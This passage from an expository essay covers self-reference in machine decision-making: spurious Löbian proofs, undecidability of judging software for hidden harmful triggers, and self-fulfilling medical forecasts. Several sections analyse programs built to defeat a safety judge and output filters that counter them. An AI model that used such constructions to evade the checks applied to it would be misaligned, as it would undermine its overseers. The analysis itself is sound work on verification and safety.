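All these agents run into trouble because they can derive what they will do from their own code. A proposal in a discussion of *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* has the agent evaluate each act x by removing its source code from the axioms, adding "A = x" in its place and looking for a proof of what U returns. With A = 5, the robot proves that five people survive, and with A = 10, that ten do. It can no longer prove that either supposition is false, so neither conditional is vacuous.

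This also improves the robot's reasoning in the first version of Troll Bridge. If "the robot crosses" is an axiom, PA no longer proves that the bridge will blow up. The robot is then rightly unsure whether PA is consistent, and it may decide to cross if it can weigh probabilities.

The drawback is that someone has to separate the agent from the rest of the world, and the original method was attractive because it made this unnecessary. For example, the predictor's program may give the same output as A but have different code. If the robot replaces only A, the contents of box B stay fixed, so it takes both boxes, as CDT recommends. To get FDT's answer, the designer must also replace the predictor's program, which requires already knowing that the two programs are connected.

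Garrabrant describes a case in which agents draw the line between what is open and what is fixed in the wrong place. Two robots with the same code each choose between 5 and 10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Suppose each robot treats its own act as open but derives its twin's act from the code. It can prove that the two acts match, which gives it a reason to take 10. If it can also prove that its twin takes 5, it has a reason to take 5. If its program takes 5 whenever its proofs conflict, then by Löb's theorem it can prove that its twin takes 5, and both robots take 5. The reader whose proposal Garrabrant was criticizing replied that each robot would keep a tiny chance of either act, so neither could prove that they would match. But that reply blocks the bad reasoning by giving up the fact that the robots' acts match.

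People looking at a problem from outside can easily suppose that the program in it acts differently, even though Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory theory of such suppositions. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is easy because anyone who can imagine putting a different agent into the problem has already separated the agent from its world, which is most of what the supposition requires.

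### A robot that represents its own intentions

Some researchers in machine ethics give a robot knowledge of itself by describing its mental states instead of its code. They use a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). In DCEC, the formula K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows at time t that φ, and similar formulas express belief, desire, intention and obligation. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, note that DCEC has been used to model virtue ethics, *akrasia* (giving in to temptation against one's principles) and the doctrine of double effect.

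*Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, by Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, uses a version that distinguishes thoughts about oneself from thoughts about someone who happens to be oneself. For example, the philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper who was making a mess. He could do something about it only when he realized he was that shopper.

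In one simulation, a virus makes a robot attack a wounded comrade whenever it forms the intention to help him. One version of the robot has no concept of which acts are its own, so it attributes to itself intentions both to help and to harm, and reaches a contradiction. A second version checks whether the act it sees itself doing comes from its own intention. It finds that the attack does not and shuts itself down, which prevents the attack but leaves the comrade without help.

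DCEC therefore addresses whether an act is really the robot's own, which the proof-based agents never check. It avoids the five-and-ten problem mainly because the robot in the simulation does not reason about what its own program can prove, which is what causes the problem. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) comes closer to that problem. The doctrine permits some acts with harmful side effects, if the agent does not intend the harm or use it as a means, and the good sufficiently outweighs it. The paper's test depends partly on what the robot's axioms prove. For instance, they must not prove that the act is forbidden.

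They keep the test outside the robot's formal language and warn that adding a way to talk about provability requires care, so an engineer can verify that an act passes, but the robot itself may not know this. Löb's theorem justifies their caution, because the spurious proof begins when a robot reasons about what it can prove.

The calculus does not yet include a way to compare an act with one the robot will not do. Bello and colleagues leave to future work the conditionals needed to ask whether an agent could have acted otherwise. Their monitor would not help in the rafts case, because if a spurious proof led the robot to intend to save five people, the monitor would allow the act as matching the intention.

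## A machine that must judge another program

The robots at the rafts and the bridge went wrong by reasoning about their own code. A robot may also have to judge code that somebody else wrote. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler showed in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) that such a robot can face a question with a clear moral answer that no general method can find.

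This case grew out of variations on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. In the first version, children are on one track and workers on the other, so neither choice is wholly right. In the second, the trolley is heading for an empty track. A villain is about to switch it towards the workers, and you can stop her only by shooting her. Unknown to you, she is changing her mind. In the third, she does pull the lever, but rust has jammed the switch. You should not shoot in either of the last two versions, but you lack the facts you would need to know this.

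### The engineer and the switch

In the fourth version, the same woman claims to have reformed, and she personally delivers software to control the repaired switch, along with its source code. If the software would never direct a train onto a track where people are working, a robot must release her and let her install it. If any input, such as a certain date or sequence of signals, would make the software do so, the robot must keep her in custody. The robot has no time limit for deciding. Englert and colleagues leave honest programming mistakes aside, so the engineer is guilty whenever the software is dangerous.

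Real programs have contained hidden functions of this kind. Some programmers have hidden pictures of their team in a product, and the Michelangelo virus activated only on a particular date.

The robot has all the relevant information, and the code fully determines what the software will do. The robot's verdict doesn't change the code, so c(release) and c(hold), in the notation used for the flood, contain the same facts about the software, and the right decision is stable. Self-reference appears only in the proof that the robot cannot always find this decision, which uses a program that responds to a verdict on itself.

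### Why no program can solve the halting problem

The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly in every case, so the problem is called undecidable.

If the program eventually stops, running it for long enough will show that. But if it is still running after a million steps, it might stop at the next step or never. A general method would therefore have to recognize the programs that never stop.

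Suppose that such a method exists, and call it H. Given the text of a program and an input, H always answers correctly whether the program stops on that input. The text of a program can itself be an input, as it is for a compiler. So a programmer who had H could write another program, C, that takes the text of any program B and does the following:

1. C uses H to find out whether B stops when B's input is its own text.
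2. If H answers yes, C enters an endless loop.
3. If H answers no, C stops.

When C is given its own text, it loops forever if H answers that C will stop, and it stops if H answers that C will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, although we assumed that it is always right, so H cannot exist.

Running a program like C creates no paradox, because C does one definite thing. Suppose a company sells a halting checker that it claims always works, and a customer builds C from it. Either the checker gives a wrong answer about C, or it never answers and C waits at its first step forever. The same trick made Plato's oath at Buridan's bridge impossible to keep, but here it only refutes the company's claim.

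### From halting to the switch

Englert and colleagues prove that the robot's question is still undecidable even if the engineer promises that her software runs in linear time, meaning that for some constant c, it finishes within c·n + c steps on every input of n bits. Such software never runs forever, so the robot doesn't have to ask whether a run will end.

Their proof is a reduction, a method that turns every question of one kind into a question of another kind with the same answer. Take any program B and any input y. From these, a simple procedure can write railway software S that contains both and that responds to a sequence of n signals as follows:

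1. S simulates the first n steps of B on y.
2. If B has stopped by then, S sends the train towards the workers.
3. Otherwise, S keeps the train on the main line.

S always finishes quickly because it simulates only as many steps as there are signals. (Counting the steps without exceeding the time limit takes a special technique, which Englert and colleagues cite.)

If B stops at step 5,000, S behaves perfectly on every sequence of fewer than 5,000 signals and endangers the workers on every longer one. If B never stops, S is harmless. So S can endanger the workers if and only if B stops on y. A robot that could judge all railway software could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

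A robot with unlimited time can still catch every guilty engineer. It tries each sequence of one signal, then each sequence of two, and so on. Each test ends, so the robot eventually reaches a sequence that exposes the software, if there is one. But if the software is harmless, the robot never runs out of sequences to test, and an innocent engineer stays in custody forever.

The proof depends on sequences of unlimited length. Suppose instead that the controller resets every night and can receive at most 40 on-off signals a day. The robot then has about 2.2 trillion sequences to test, which takes 37 minutes at a billion a second. With a limit of 100 signals a day, the problem is still decidable, but testing them all would take the same robot about 80 trillion years.

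This difference matters for *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), which recommends designing AI systems that always reach a final state in a finite number of steps. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), claims that once halting is guaranteed, other properties become decidable, including whether the system does what its designers intended. Its main example is a neural network whose input is always L bits long, so there are 2^L cases to check. But the engineer's software also halts on every input, and no algorithm can judge all such software, because its inputs can be of any length. Guaranteed halting therefore makes such properties decidable only if the length of the inputs is also limited.

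### What the theorem leaves open

An undecidable problem is a family of questions, and any single question in it may be easy. A short program that searches for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is at least 3, never stops. Andrew Wiles settled this in 1994 by proving Fermat's Last Theorem, even though the general halting problem is undecidable. Similarly, a robot may be able to judge the software of every engineer it ever meets.

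Under Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to other properties, no algorithm can tell for every program whether what the program computes has a certain property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that the theorem concerns only what a program computes, not how it is built. For example, an algorithm can easily check how many internal states a machine has. Fox therefore rejects using the theorem as a general proof that nobody can decide whether a machine is moral or safely contained.

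The distinction could help the engineer. If her software contains no instruction that can move the switch, the robot can confirm this by reading the code, without working out what the software does on every input.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that any non-trivial alignment property is undecidable for an AGI that can run arbitrary programs. It notes that the theorem covers only behavior over all inputs. But an AGI would be a single system, and its designers could choose a structure they know how to verify. The conclusion is more convincing for an inspector who must evaluate any system submitted. It also applies to a single system if the inspector must predict its response to every possible input, because an input could instruct it to run an arbitrary program.

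Englert and colleagues make no claim about how often the hard cases occur. "Most" is difficult to define among infinitely many programs, because the proportion of hard cases can depend on how one writes the programs down. Even if hard cases were rare, the railway could still face one, because a malicious engineer would not pick her software at random.

Real computers also have finite memory. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M states, so if it runs for more than 2^M steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. In principle, this makes halting decidable for every real computer. But as Melo and colleagues point out, a single megabit of memory already gives about 2^1,000,000 states, which is far too many to check.

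Replacing the robot with a human guard may not avoid the problem. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about what a human could do. Whether the limit applies to people depends on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything that a physical system can. Fox defends the thesis by arguing that known physics offers no way around the limit. If the thesis is true and human judgment is a physical process, no guard can reliably judge all software either. People who think the mind can do something no computer can may reject this conclusion, but they would still have to show that this ability helps with reading railway software.

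### Whether a moral agent must always decide

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses the halting problem to argue that a machine that learns its moral principles from examples cannot be a moral agent. He holds that a moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation and in the time available, and that nobody can guarantee that such a machine can.

In Passamonti's example, a military drone has decided to strike a base that houses enemy aircraft when civilians gather near the target. The drone must decide again, consistently with its commitments to destroy military targets, minimize collateral damage and respect international law. If its calculation never ends, the drone strikes the base without having reached a new decision. Passamonti imagines a separate "Moral Checking Machine" whose only task is to determine whether the drone will reach a decision, and he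 argues that no such machine could do so with certainty.

The halting problem rules out a checker that works for every program, but the drone runs only one, and its designers can choose a program that is sure to stop. For example, they could give it two seconds to reconsider and make it abort the strike if it has not finished by then. Some systems that learn from examples don't need a time limit. As Melo and colleagues note, an ordinary feed-forward neural network does a fixed amount of calculation on every input, so it always produces an output. Passamonti stresses that nobody can inspect such a system and see what it has learned. That is a good reason to doubt its answers, but it will still produce them.

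Passamonti could reply that a drone that aborts because its time has run out has not made a moral decision. On his view, an agent does not act morally if it fails to decide and lets an earlier plan take its course. He claims without evidence that a human operator would always decide, even if only to continue the strike, but people freeze too. If an operator who continues counts as having decided, a drone that aborts under a rule its designers chose for that situation seems to have at least as good a claim to having decided.

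Passamonti says he reaches the same conclusions as Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, without the complex mathematics. But Stenseke is mostly concerned with intractable problems, which a computer can solve but which may take an unrealistic amount of time. Suppose a rescue robot can carry out any combination of n tasks, and the tasks help or hinder each other. The robot then has to evaluate each of the 2ⁿ − 1 combinations as a whole. At a billion combinations a second, this takes about one second for 30 tasks, 13 days for 50 and 37 years for 60.

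Stenseke finds similar difficulties whether a machine calculates consequences, follows rules or learns virtues from examples. In many cases, even finding an approximate answer is intractable. A few of the problems are undecidable, such as planning over an unlimited future when the agent can observe only part of its surroundings. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that designers should aim to make the best use of limited resources.

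This is a better argument than Passamonti's because it rests on problems that real machines have to solve. But it depends on a very demanding idea of perfection, in which a machine must find the best answer in every case, even the hardest. A robot with only ten tasks can check all 1,023 combinations almost instantly. Stenseke also warns that applying his results to people involves speculative assumptions about how they make moral decisions.

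He then proposes the Moral Tractability Thesis. Part of it is that an agent should be able to do the calculations required by any moral theory meant to guide it. The rule that the robot must hold the engineer if and only if her software could endanger workers fails this test, so under the thesis, her case is a reason to give the robot a different rule.

### The Executioner Paradox

In the railway case, the robot's rule is consistent but too hard to follow. The Executioner Paradox, a puzzle published in 2024, involves rules that conflict. A machine judges programs by a set of safety rules and can run each program, reject it or stop itself. Another program studies these rules and writes a third program, P, designed to make the machine stop itself. But under the rules, the machine also commits a safety violation if it stops itself.

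The published proof that this leads to a contradiction has the following steps:

1. Assume that the machine can always either run or reject a program without contradiction.
2. Give it P, which someone has designed to make it stop itself.
3. If the machine runs P, this contradicts P's purpose.
4. If it rejects P, this also contradicts P's purpose.
5. If it stops itself, this contradicts the assumption in step 1.
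6. So the machine cannot evaluate P without contradiction.

Steps 3 and 4 treat P's purpose as a fact about what will happen. If a burglar makes a key to open a certain lock and the lock stays shut, the burglar has failed, but there is no contradiction. Likewise, if the machine rejects P and carries on working, P has simply failed. Some machines are immune to every such program. For example, a machine that rejects whatever it receives without reading it never stops itself.

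Step 5 has a different fault. The machine's description allows three outcomes, but step 1 assumes that only two occur. If the machine stops itself, that assumption is false. This does not make the machine's behavior contradictory, because stopping itself is one of the three allowed outcomes.

The remaining problem is that one rule requires the machine to stop itself under certain conditions, while another forbids it ever to do so. If a program brings about those conditions, the machine has to break one of the rules. The proof also assumes that the machine's rules are consistent, which cannot be true if they include these two. Anyone can find the conflict by comparing the rules, without any theory of computation, and a designer can remove it by letting one rule override the other. One suggested remedy is to make the machine choose at random, but it would still break one of the rules.

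### A program that does harm when called safe

A similar argument is sound and doesn't mention purposes. Suppose a judge J examines programs and calls each one "safe" or "unsafe". A program is in fact safe if it never does harm. Suppose also that a program D can consult J's verdict on D, and does harm exactly when J calls it safe.

| J's verdict on D | What D does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | harm | J is wrong |
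| Unsafe | nothing harmful | J is wrong |
| None | nothing harmful, because it is still waiting | J is silent |

So no judge can give a correct verdict on every program. D defeats J in the same way that C defeated the halting checker. Melo and colleagues describe a similar program that otherwise behaves like an ordinary AI model. D can refer to its own text because any program can be given access to a copy of itself, as computer scientists have known since Turing's time.

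Neither verdict on D is stable, so J is in the same position as the flood official choosing a road. The engineer's software, by contrast, did not react to the robot's verdict, and one verdict on it was stable.

D works only if it can find out J's verdict. It cannot do this if the verdict depends on information D lacks, such as the result of a private coin toss by J. A time limit can also protect J. Suppose J only has to determine whether a program will do harm within its first minute, and does so by running the program for a minute and reporting the result. D cannot learn this verdict in time to act on it, because J takes at least a minute to reach it. So D does nothing harmful in that minute, and J correctly reports this, though D may still do harm later.

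### Rejecting whatever lacks a proof

As the table shows, J can choose which mistake to make. Suppose J approves a program only if it finds a proof within an hour that the program never does harm, and otherwise rejects it. Then J never approves a harmful program, as long as its axioms are true and its description of the program is accurate.

This includes D. If J approved D, it would have found a proof that D is harmless, so D would be harmless. But D does harm whenever J approves it, so J cannot approve it. After an hour J rejects D, and D does nothing. J's only mistake is rejecting a harmless program.

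Anyone who trusts J's proofs can use this argument to conclude that D is harmless. J cannot use the argument, because Löb's theorem prevents J from proving that whatever it proves is true. A second judge with two hours could run J on D, get the rejection and certify D as harmless. But then someone could write a new program that consults the second judge.

Cautious judges also reject some harmless programs that don't react to any verdict. If every harmless piece of railway software had a proof of its harmlessness, the robot could alternate between testing another sequence of signals and checking another possible proof. A test would eventually expose any dangerous software, and the robot would eventually find the proof for any harmless software. The robot could therefore judge all railway software, which is impossible. So whatever reliable proof system the robot uses, some harmless software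 can't be proved harmless in that system, and a longer time limit won't help.

Englert and colleagues recommend requiring the producer of an intelligent machine to submit a specification of what the software should do, the software itself, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof always ends, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, whereas searching for a proof may never end. The robot then only has to judge whether the proof it received is valid, which is decidable, rather than whether the software is harmless. Requiring a proof seems fair, since an honest engineer should be able to explain why her software is safe.

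Writing the proof takes work, and the engineer may have to replace good software with a simpler version that she can verify. The proof also covers only what the specification mentions. For example, software that keeps every train in the station would satisfy the requirement never to send a train towards workers. Nor would a proof about the code rule out a switch sticking because of rust. Englert and colleagues also want the machine to keep a tamper-proof log, so that investigators can work out what caused a failure.

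### When caution does harm

Rejecting the software delays the railway a little, but keeping an innocent engineer in custody is a serious wrong. In this case, the robot must either free her and install the software or do neither. A better rule would separate the two decisions. The robot would install the software only if it has a proof that the software is harmless, and hold the engineer only if it has found an input on which the software endangers someone. If it has neither the proof nor such an input, it should free her and not install the software. A guilty engineer may then escape before the tests expose her, but her software puts no worker at risk, and the robot never holds anyone whose software is harmless.

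The railway could also check the software's commands instead of the software itself. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a default output that it accepts. At the switch, a separate device could block any command that would send a train onto a track where people are working, and keep the train on the main line. The device only needs data on which tracks have people on them now, not a prediction of what the software might do on every future input. The filter also works against D, because it checks an output that D has already produced and can no longer change in response.

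Such a filter slows the system, and the default output may be less useful than the one it replaces. The filter can also miss harm that builds up from individually acceptable commands, such as a series of small delays that ends with two trains in the same tunnel. Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty to be defining which outputs are acceptable.

Some situations have no safe default. Englert and colleagues imagine terrorists who tamper with the software of self-driving cars so that whole convoys crash. The army sends drones to inspect the software of suspicious convoys and to use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. A drone that attacks whenever it lacks proof of innocence will kill people whose cars were working properly, while one that attacks only with proof of malice may let a convoy drive on and crash.

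Englert and colleagues worry that a government could use the theorem to excuse an unlawful killing by such a drone as an unpreventable mistake. This would be a bad excuse because, although the theorem implies that the drone cannot classify every program correctly, a drone that waits for proof of malice errs by failing to attack. If it kills innocent people because it could not settle the question, the cause is its designers' decision to make it attack when in doubt.

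## A medical forecast that makes itself true

A forecast that a patient will die can make itself true if it leads doctors to withdraw treatment. Doctors and ethicists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It has the same structure as a self-reinforcing decision, such as the flood official's choice of a shelter. A program that does harm whenever a judge calls it safe has the opposite effect, because it makes the judge's verdicts false.

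### Two forecasts that both come true

Suppose a system forecasts each intensive care patient's chance of survival, and doctors withdraw treatment if the forecast is below 20 per cent. Suppose also that, of 100 similar patients, 30 would survive with treatment and none without it.

If the system forecasts a survival rate of 0 per cent for these 100 patients, doctors withdraw treatment and all of them die. If it forecasts 30 per cent, doctors continue treatment and 30 survive. Either forecast would come true, so checking it against the results would not reveal a mistake.

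A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with survival counted as 1 and death as 0. Lower scores are better. The forecast of 0 scores a perfect 0. The forecast of 0.3 is off by 0.7 for the 30 survivors and by 0.3 for the other 70 patients, so it scores

0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

A developer who chooses the forecast with the better score therefore chooses the one that leads to 30 more deaths. It scores better because withdrawing treatment makes the outcome certain and so easier to forecast.

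### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of how acting on a prediction changes the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of a model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a case Z, such as the squared error. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the outcomes it helps to bring about:

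PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk:

θ_PO = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ).

It is performatively stable if no other model would fit the outcomes of its own use better:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ).

The formulas differ only in which outcomes they use. We find an optimal model by comparing each candidate on the outcomes it would produce. We check whether a model is stable by holding its outcomes fixed and comparing every candidate on them. In intensive care, where θ is the forecast for the group, 0 and 0.3 are both stable, but only 0 is optimal.

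Developers often deal with changing data by retraining the model on the latest outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is β-smooth, which means that its slope changes at most β times as fast as the model or the data.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ.
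- The outcomes are ε-sensitive, which means that a change in the model shifts the distribution by at most ε times as much, and ε is less than γ/β.

For the squared error of a single forecast, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1, which means that survival must change by less than the forecast does. Suppose there is no threshold, but staff put more effort into patients with better forecasts, so that the survival rate is 0.12 + 0.6θ and ε is 0.6. If the first forecast is 0.8, 60 per cent of patients survive and the retrained forecast is 0.6. The next forecasts are 0.48 and 0.408, and later ones approach 0.3, where the forecast equals the survival rate.

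If the conditions fail, retraining may never settle. Suppose nurses visit every discharged patient whose forecast risk of returning to hospital is at least one half, and patients always stay well with a visit and always return without one. If the forecast is 1 for everyone, nurses visit everyone and no one returns, so the retrained forecast is 0. Nurses then visit no one, everyone returns, and the next forecast is 1 again. The forecast is self-frustrating, like the choice between the two roads, and it alternates forever, as in a more abstract example from Perdomo and colleagues.

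The 20 per cent threshold also violates the conditions, because survival jumps when the forecast crosses it. Retraining still settles here, but at 0 if the first forecast is below 0.2 and at 0.3 otherwise. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, calls finding a stable model the first algorithmic goal in managing such predictions, and describes a modified form of retraining that prevents large jumps between versions. In this unit, smaller steps would only keep the forecast on the side of the threshold where it started.

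In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods for minimizing performative risk directly. When the loss measures only error, minimizing this risk can leave patients worse off. The table shows three forecasts in the example where staff effort rises with the forecast.

| Forecast | Survivors out of 100 | Performative risk | Property |
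|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.12 | Optimal |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.21 | Stable |
| 1 | 72 | 0.28 | Neither |

The forecast that saves the most people is false and has the highest risk of the three. Stability and optimality are defined in terms of the loss, and under squared error, a correctly forecast death counts as a success.

### Accurate models that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, asked when a model can harm patients while its accuracy remains good. In their main example, a medical center wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer, because it has side effects. The center builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumor, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with good forecasts. But although patients with fast-growing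 tumors die sooner on average, those tumors respond better to radiotherapy. The center therefore stops treating the people who would benefit and continues to treat those who would not.

Invented numbers show what happens to the accuracy. They assume 100 patients of each kind.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with good forecasts get it |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumors | 60 | 60 |
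| Survivors with fast-growing tumors | 40 | 10 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a model separates the two outcomes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises here because 30 more patients with bad forecasts die.

The paper's formal model has one treatment, one yes-or-no feature of the patient, and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival and doctors start reserving it for patients with good forecasts, the AUC stays the same or rises. If everyone got the treatment before, the patients who lose it are worse off whenever it would have helped them. In simulations, some harmful prediction models raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even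 without a large difference in how strongly the two groups responded to treatment.

A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people with a high forecast risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people have one, and the forecasts look less accurate. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might then abandon a model that saves lives.

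Another common test is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 per cent of the patients it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, using it has not changed outcomes. Either each group gets the same treatment as before, or the treatment changed only where it has no effect. Loss of calibration can therefore reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example, where the model forecasts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors but only 10 per cent of them survive. But if the developer retrains the model on the new data, it will forecast 10 per cent and be calibrated again.

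If the unit used to treat everyone, old records would also show that the intensive care forecast of 0 is misleading, because 30 in 100 such patients survived. The records would not reveal this if doctors were already withdrawing treatment from these patients before the system existed. Much of the evidence on coma after cardiac arrest has this problem.

### Withdrawal of treatment after cardiac arrest

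Many people remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, and most of those who die in hospital die after a decision to limit or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of self-fulfilling prognosis. A "transformative" prognosis changes the outcome, because the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. A merely "operative" one determines how the patient dies, but the outcome would have been poor anyway.

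Doctors usually can't tell which kind occurred, because the patient dies in both cases. If a test wrongly indicates severe brain damage, the death that follows makes the test look correct. Doctors do see the opposite error, when a patient with a good prognosis survives in a condition that the family finds unacceptable. Mertens and colleagues warn that this one-sided feedback may make prognoses increasingly pessimistic. New tests can also repeat the errors of old ones, because researchers check them against the same deaths.

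In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 comatose patients at one American center. Of these, 1,431 died before showing whether they could have recovered: 867 after doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers asked 38 experts what would have happened if treatment had continued, with several experts reviewing each case independently.

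| Estimated chance of waking and leaving hospital alive | Cases in which at least one expert gave this estimate | Cases in which all experts did |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 per cent | 913 | 227 |
| At least 10 per cent | 203 | 18 |

The 913 cases are 63.8 per cent of the total, but this does not mean that 913 people would have lived. A 1 per cent chance is small, and the experts often disagreed. They may also have been too pessimistic, because they knew that the patients had died and had gained their experience in a field where withdrawal keeps doctors from discovering mistaken forecasts. As a partial check, the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts the outcome. The median estimate for these patients was in the highest category, above 50 per cent.

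The timing is more worrying. A quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the arrest, and half came within 76 hours. Among patients who recovered, half took more than 47 hours to wake, and a quarter took more than 91 hours.

Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*. They followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had at most moderate disability. Single warning signs were sometimes misleading, especially early on. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well had pupils and corneas that did not respond. But none of the 16 patients with two or more bad signs at their latest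 tests within 14 days had a good outcome.

Goetze and colleagues also looked at 39 patients they had excluded because treatment was withdrawn early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of people who did poorly despite continued treatment, and unlike those of people who recovered. This suggests that most of the withdrawals did not change whether the patient recovered. Studies from South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal had little or no influence on the results, also found no false alarms when two recommended signs agreed.

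The German result is reassuring but not conclusive. It covers only 16 patients, so the true recovery rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. The doctors also knew the test results, which may have affected later care. The result supports only decisions made after repeated tests and based on more than one sign, but *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that doctors limited treatment early in about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

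Some trials now require doctors to wait before withdrawing treatment. Under the protocol in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, doctors should not withdraw treatment in the first 72 hours because of a poor neurological prognosis alone. In *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, a physician who does not know which treatment the patient received makes the prognosis and gives no advice about withdrawal. Such rules prevent the earliest mistakes, but doctors can still act on a wrong prognosis after 72 hours.

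### Forecasts under each treatment

The system in the intensive care example gives one number, which depends on what doctors do with it. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that researchers consider models that forecast the outcome under a specified treatment. If Y₁ is the patient's outcome with continued treatment, Y₀ the outcome without it, and X what doctors know about the patient, the system would report

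P(Y₁ = 1 | X) = 0.3 and P(Y₀ = 1 | X) = 0.

Both statements remain true whatever the doctors decide. Like the student who knows his chances of passing with and without study, the doctors can then compare the options before choosing. This is the best remedy because it removes the self-reference.

It is hard to estimate how patients would fare if treatment continued. If doctors always withdraw treatment from patients with a certain sign, there are no records of what happens to such patients when treatment continues. If doctors sometimes continue, the patients they keep treating may be younger or healthier than the rest. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) notes that such selection is normal in observational data and also occurs in randomized trials that let participants depart from the assigned treatment.

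Researchers could continue treatment just to see what happens, but Mertens and colleagues object that this might leave a patient in the condition everyone wanted to avoid. They suggest using data from countries where treatment is rarely withdrawn, but warn that pressure on resources and the quality of intensive care may also differ there.

Expert opinion is another substitute. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,497 patients using the estimates from Elmer's project. For 1,429 of these patients, nobody knew what would have happened with continued treatment. The table compares a neural network trained only on the known outcomes with one also trained to match the experts' estimates closely.

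| | Known outcomes only | Close fit to experts |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for patients with known outcomes | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| Brier score for the same patients | 0.116 | 0.407 |
| Average distance from the experts' estimates for the other patients | 0.410 | 0.053 |

The two models have similar AUCs but give very different forecasts. The network that used only known outcomes was much more optimistic than the experts about the patients whose outcomes were unknown. The one that followed the experts was so pessimistic about patients with known outcomes that a forecast of 50 per cent for everyone would have scored better, at 0.25. Shen and colleagues treat the balance between known outcomes and expert estimates as an explicit design choice. But a model that matches the experts may only reproduce their pessimism, because their estimates are not observed outcomes.

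### Trials that withhold the forecast

The most direct way to test whether a system helps is to give it to some clinicians and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers see the forecasts and compare how the two groups' patients fare. If clinicians without the system would treat all 100 patients in the intensive care example, a forecast of 0 would cause 30 extra deaths, and the trial would reveal them.

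But if those clinicians would already withdraw treatment from every such patient, nobody would survive in either group. The trial would correctly show that the system made nothing worse, but would not show that both groups were losing 30 patients who could have lived. A system that doctors regularly retrain might also need another trial, because its effects can change with each version.

Withholding forecasts can cause errors too. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians chose treatments for hospital cases, with AI predictions always shown, shown selectively or never shown. Hiding predictions that were likely to be wrong reduced the harm from relying on them but led clinicians to miss more conditions that needed treatment. The experiment used case records, so it measured clinicians' decisions, not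 patient outcomes.

### Scores that reward survival

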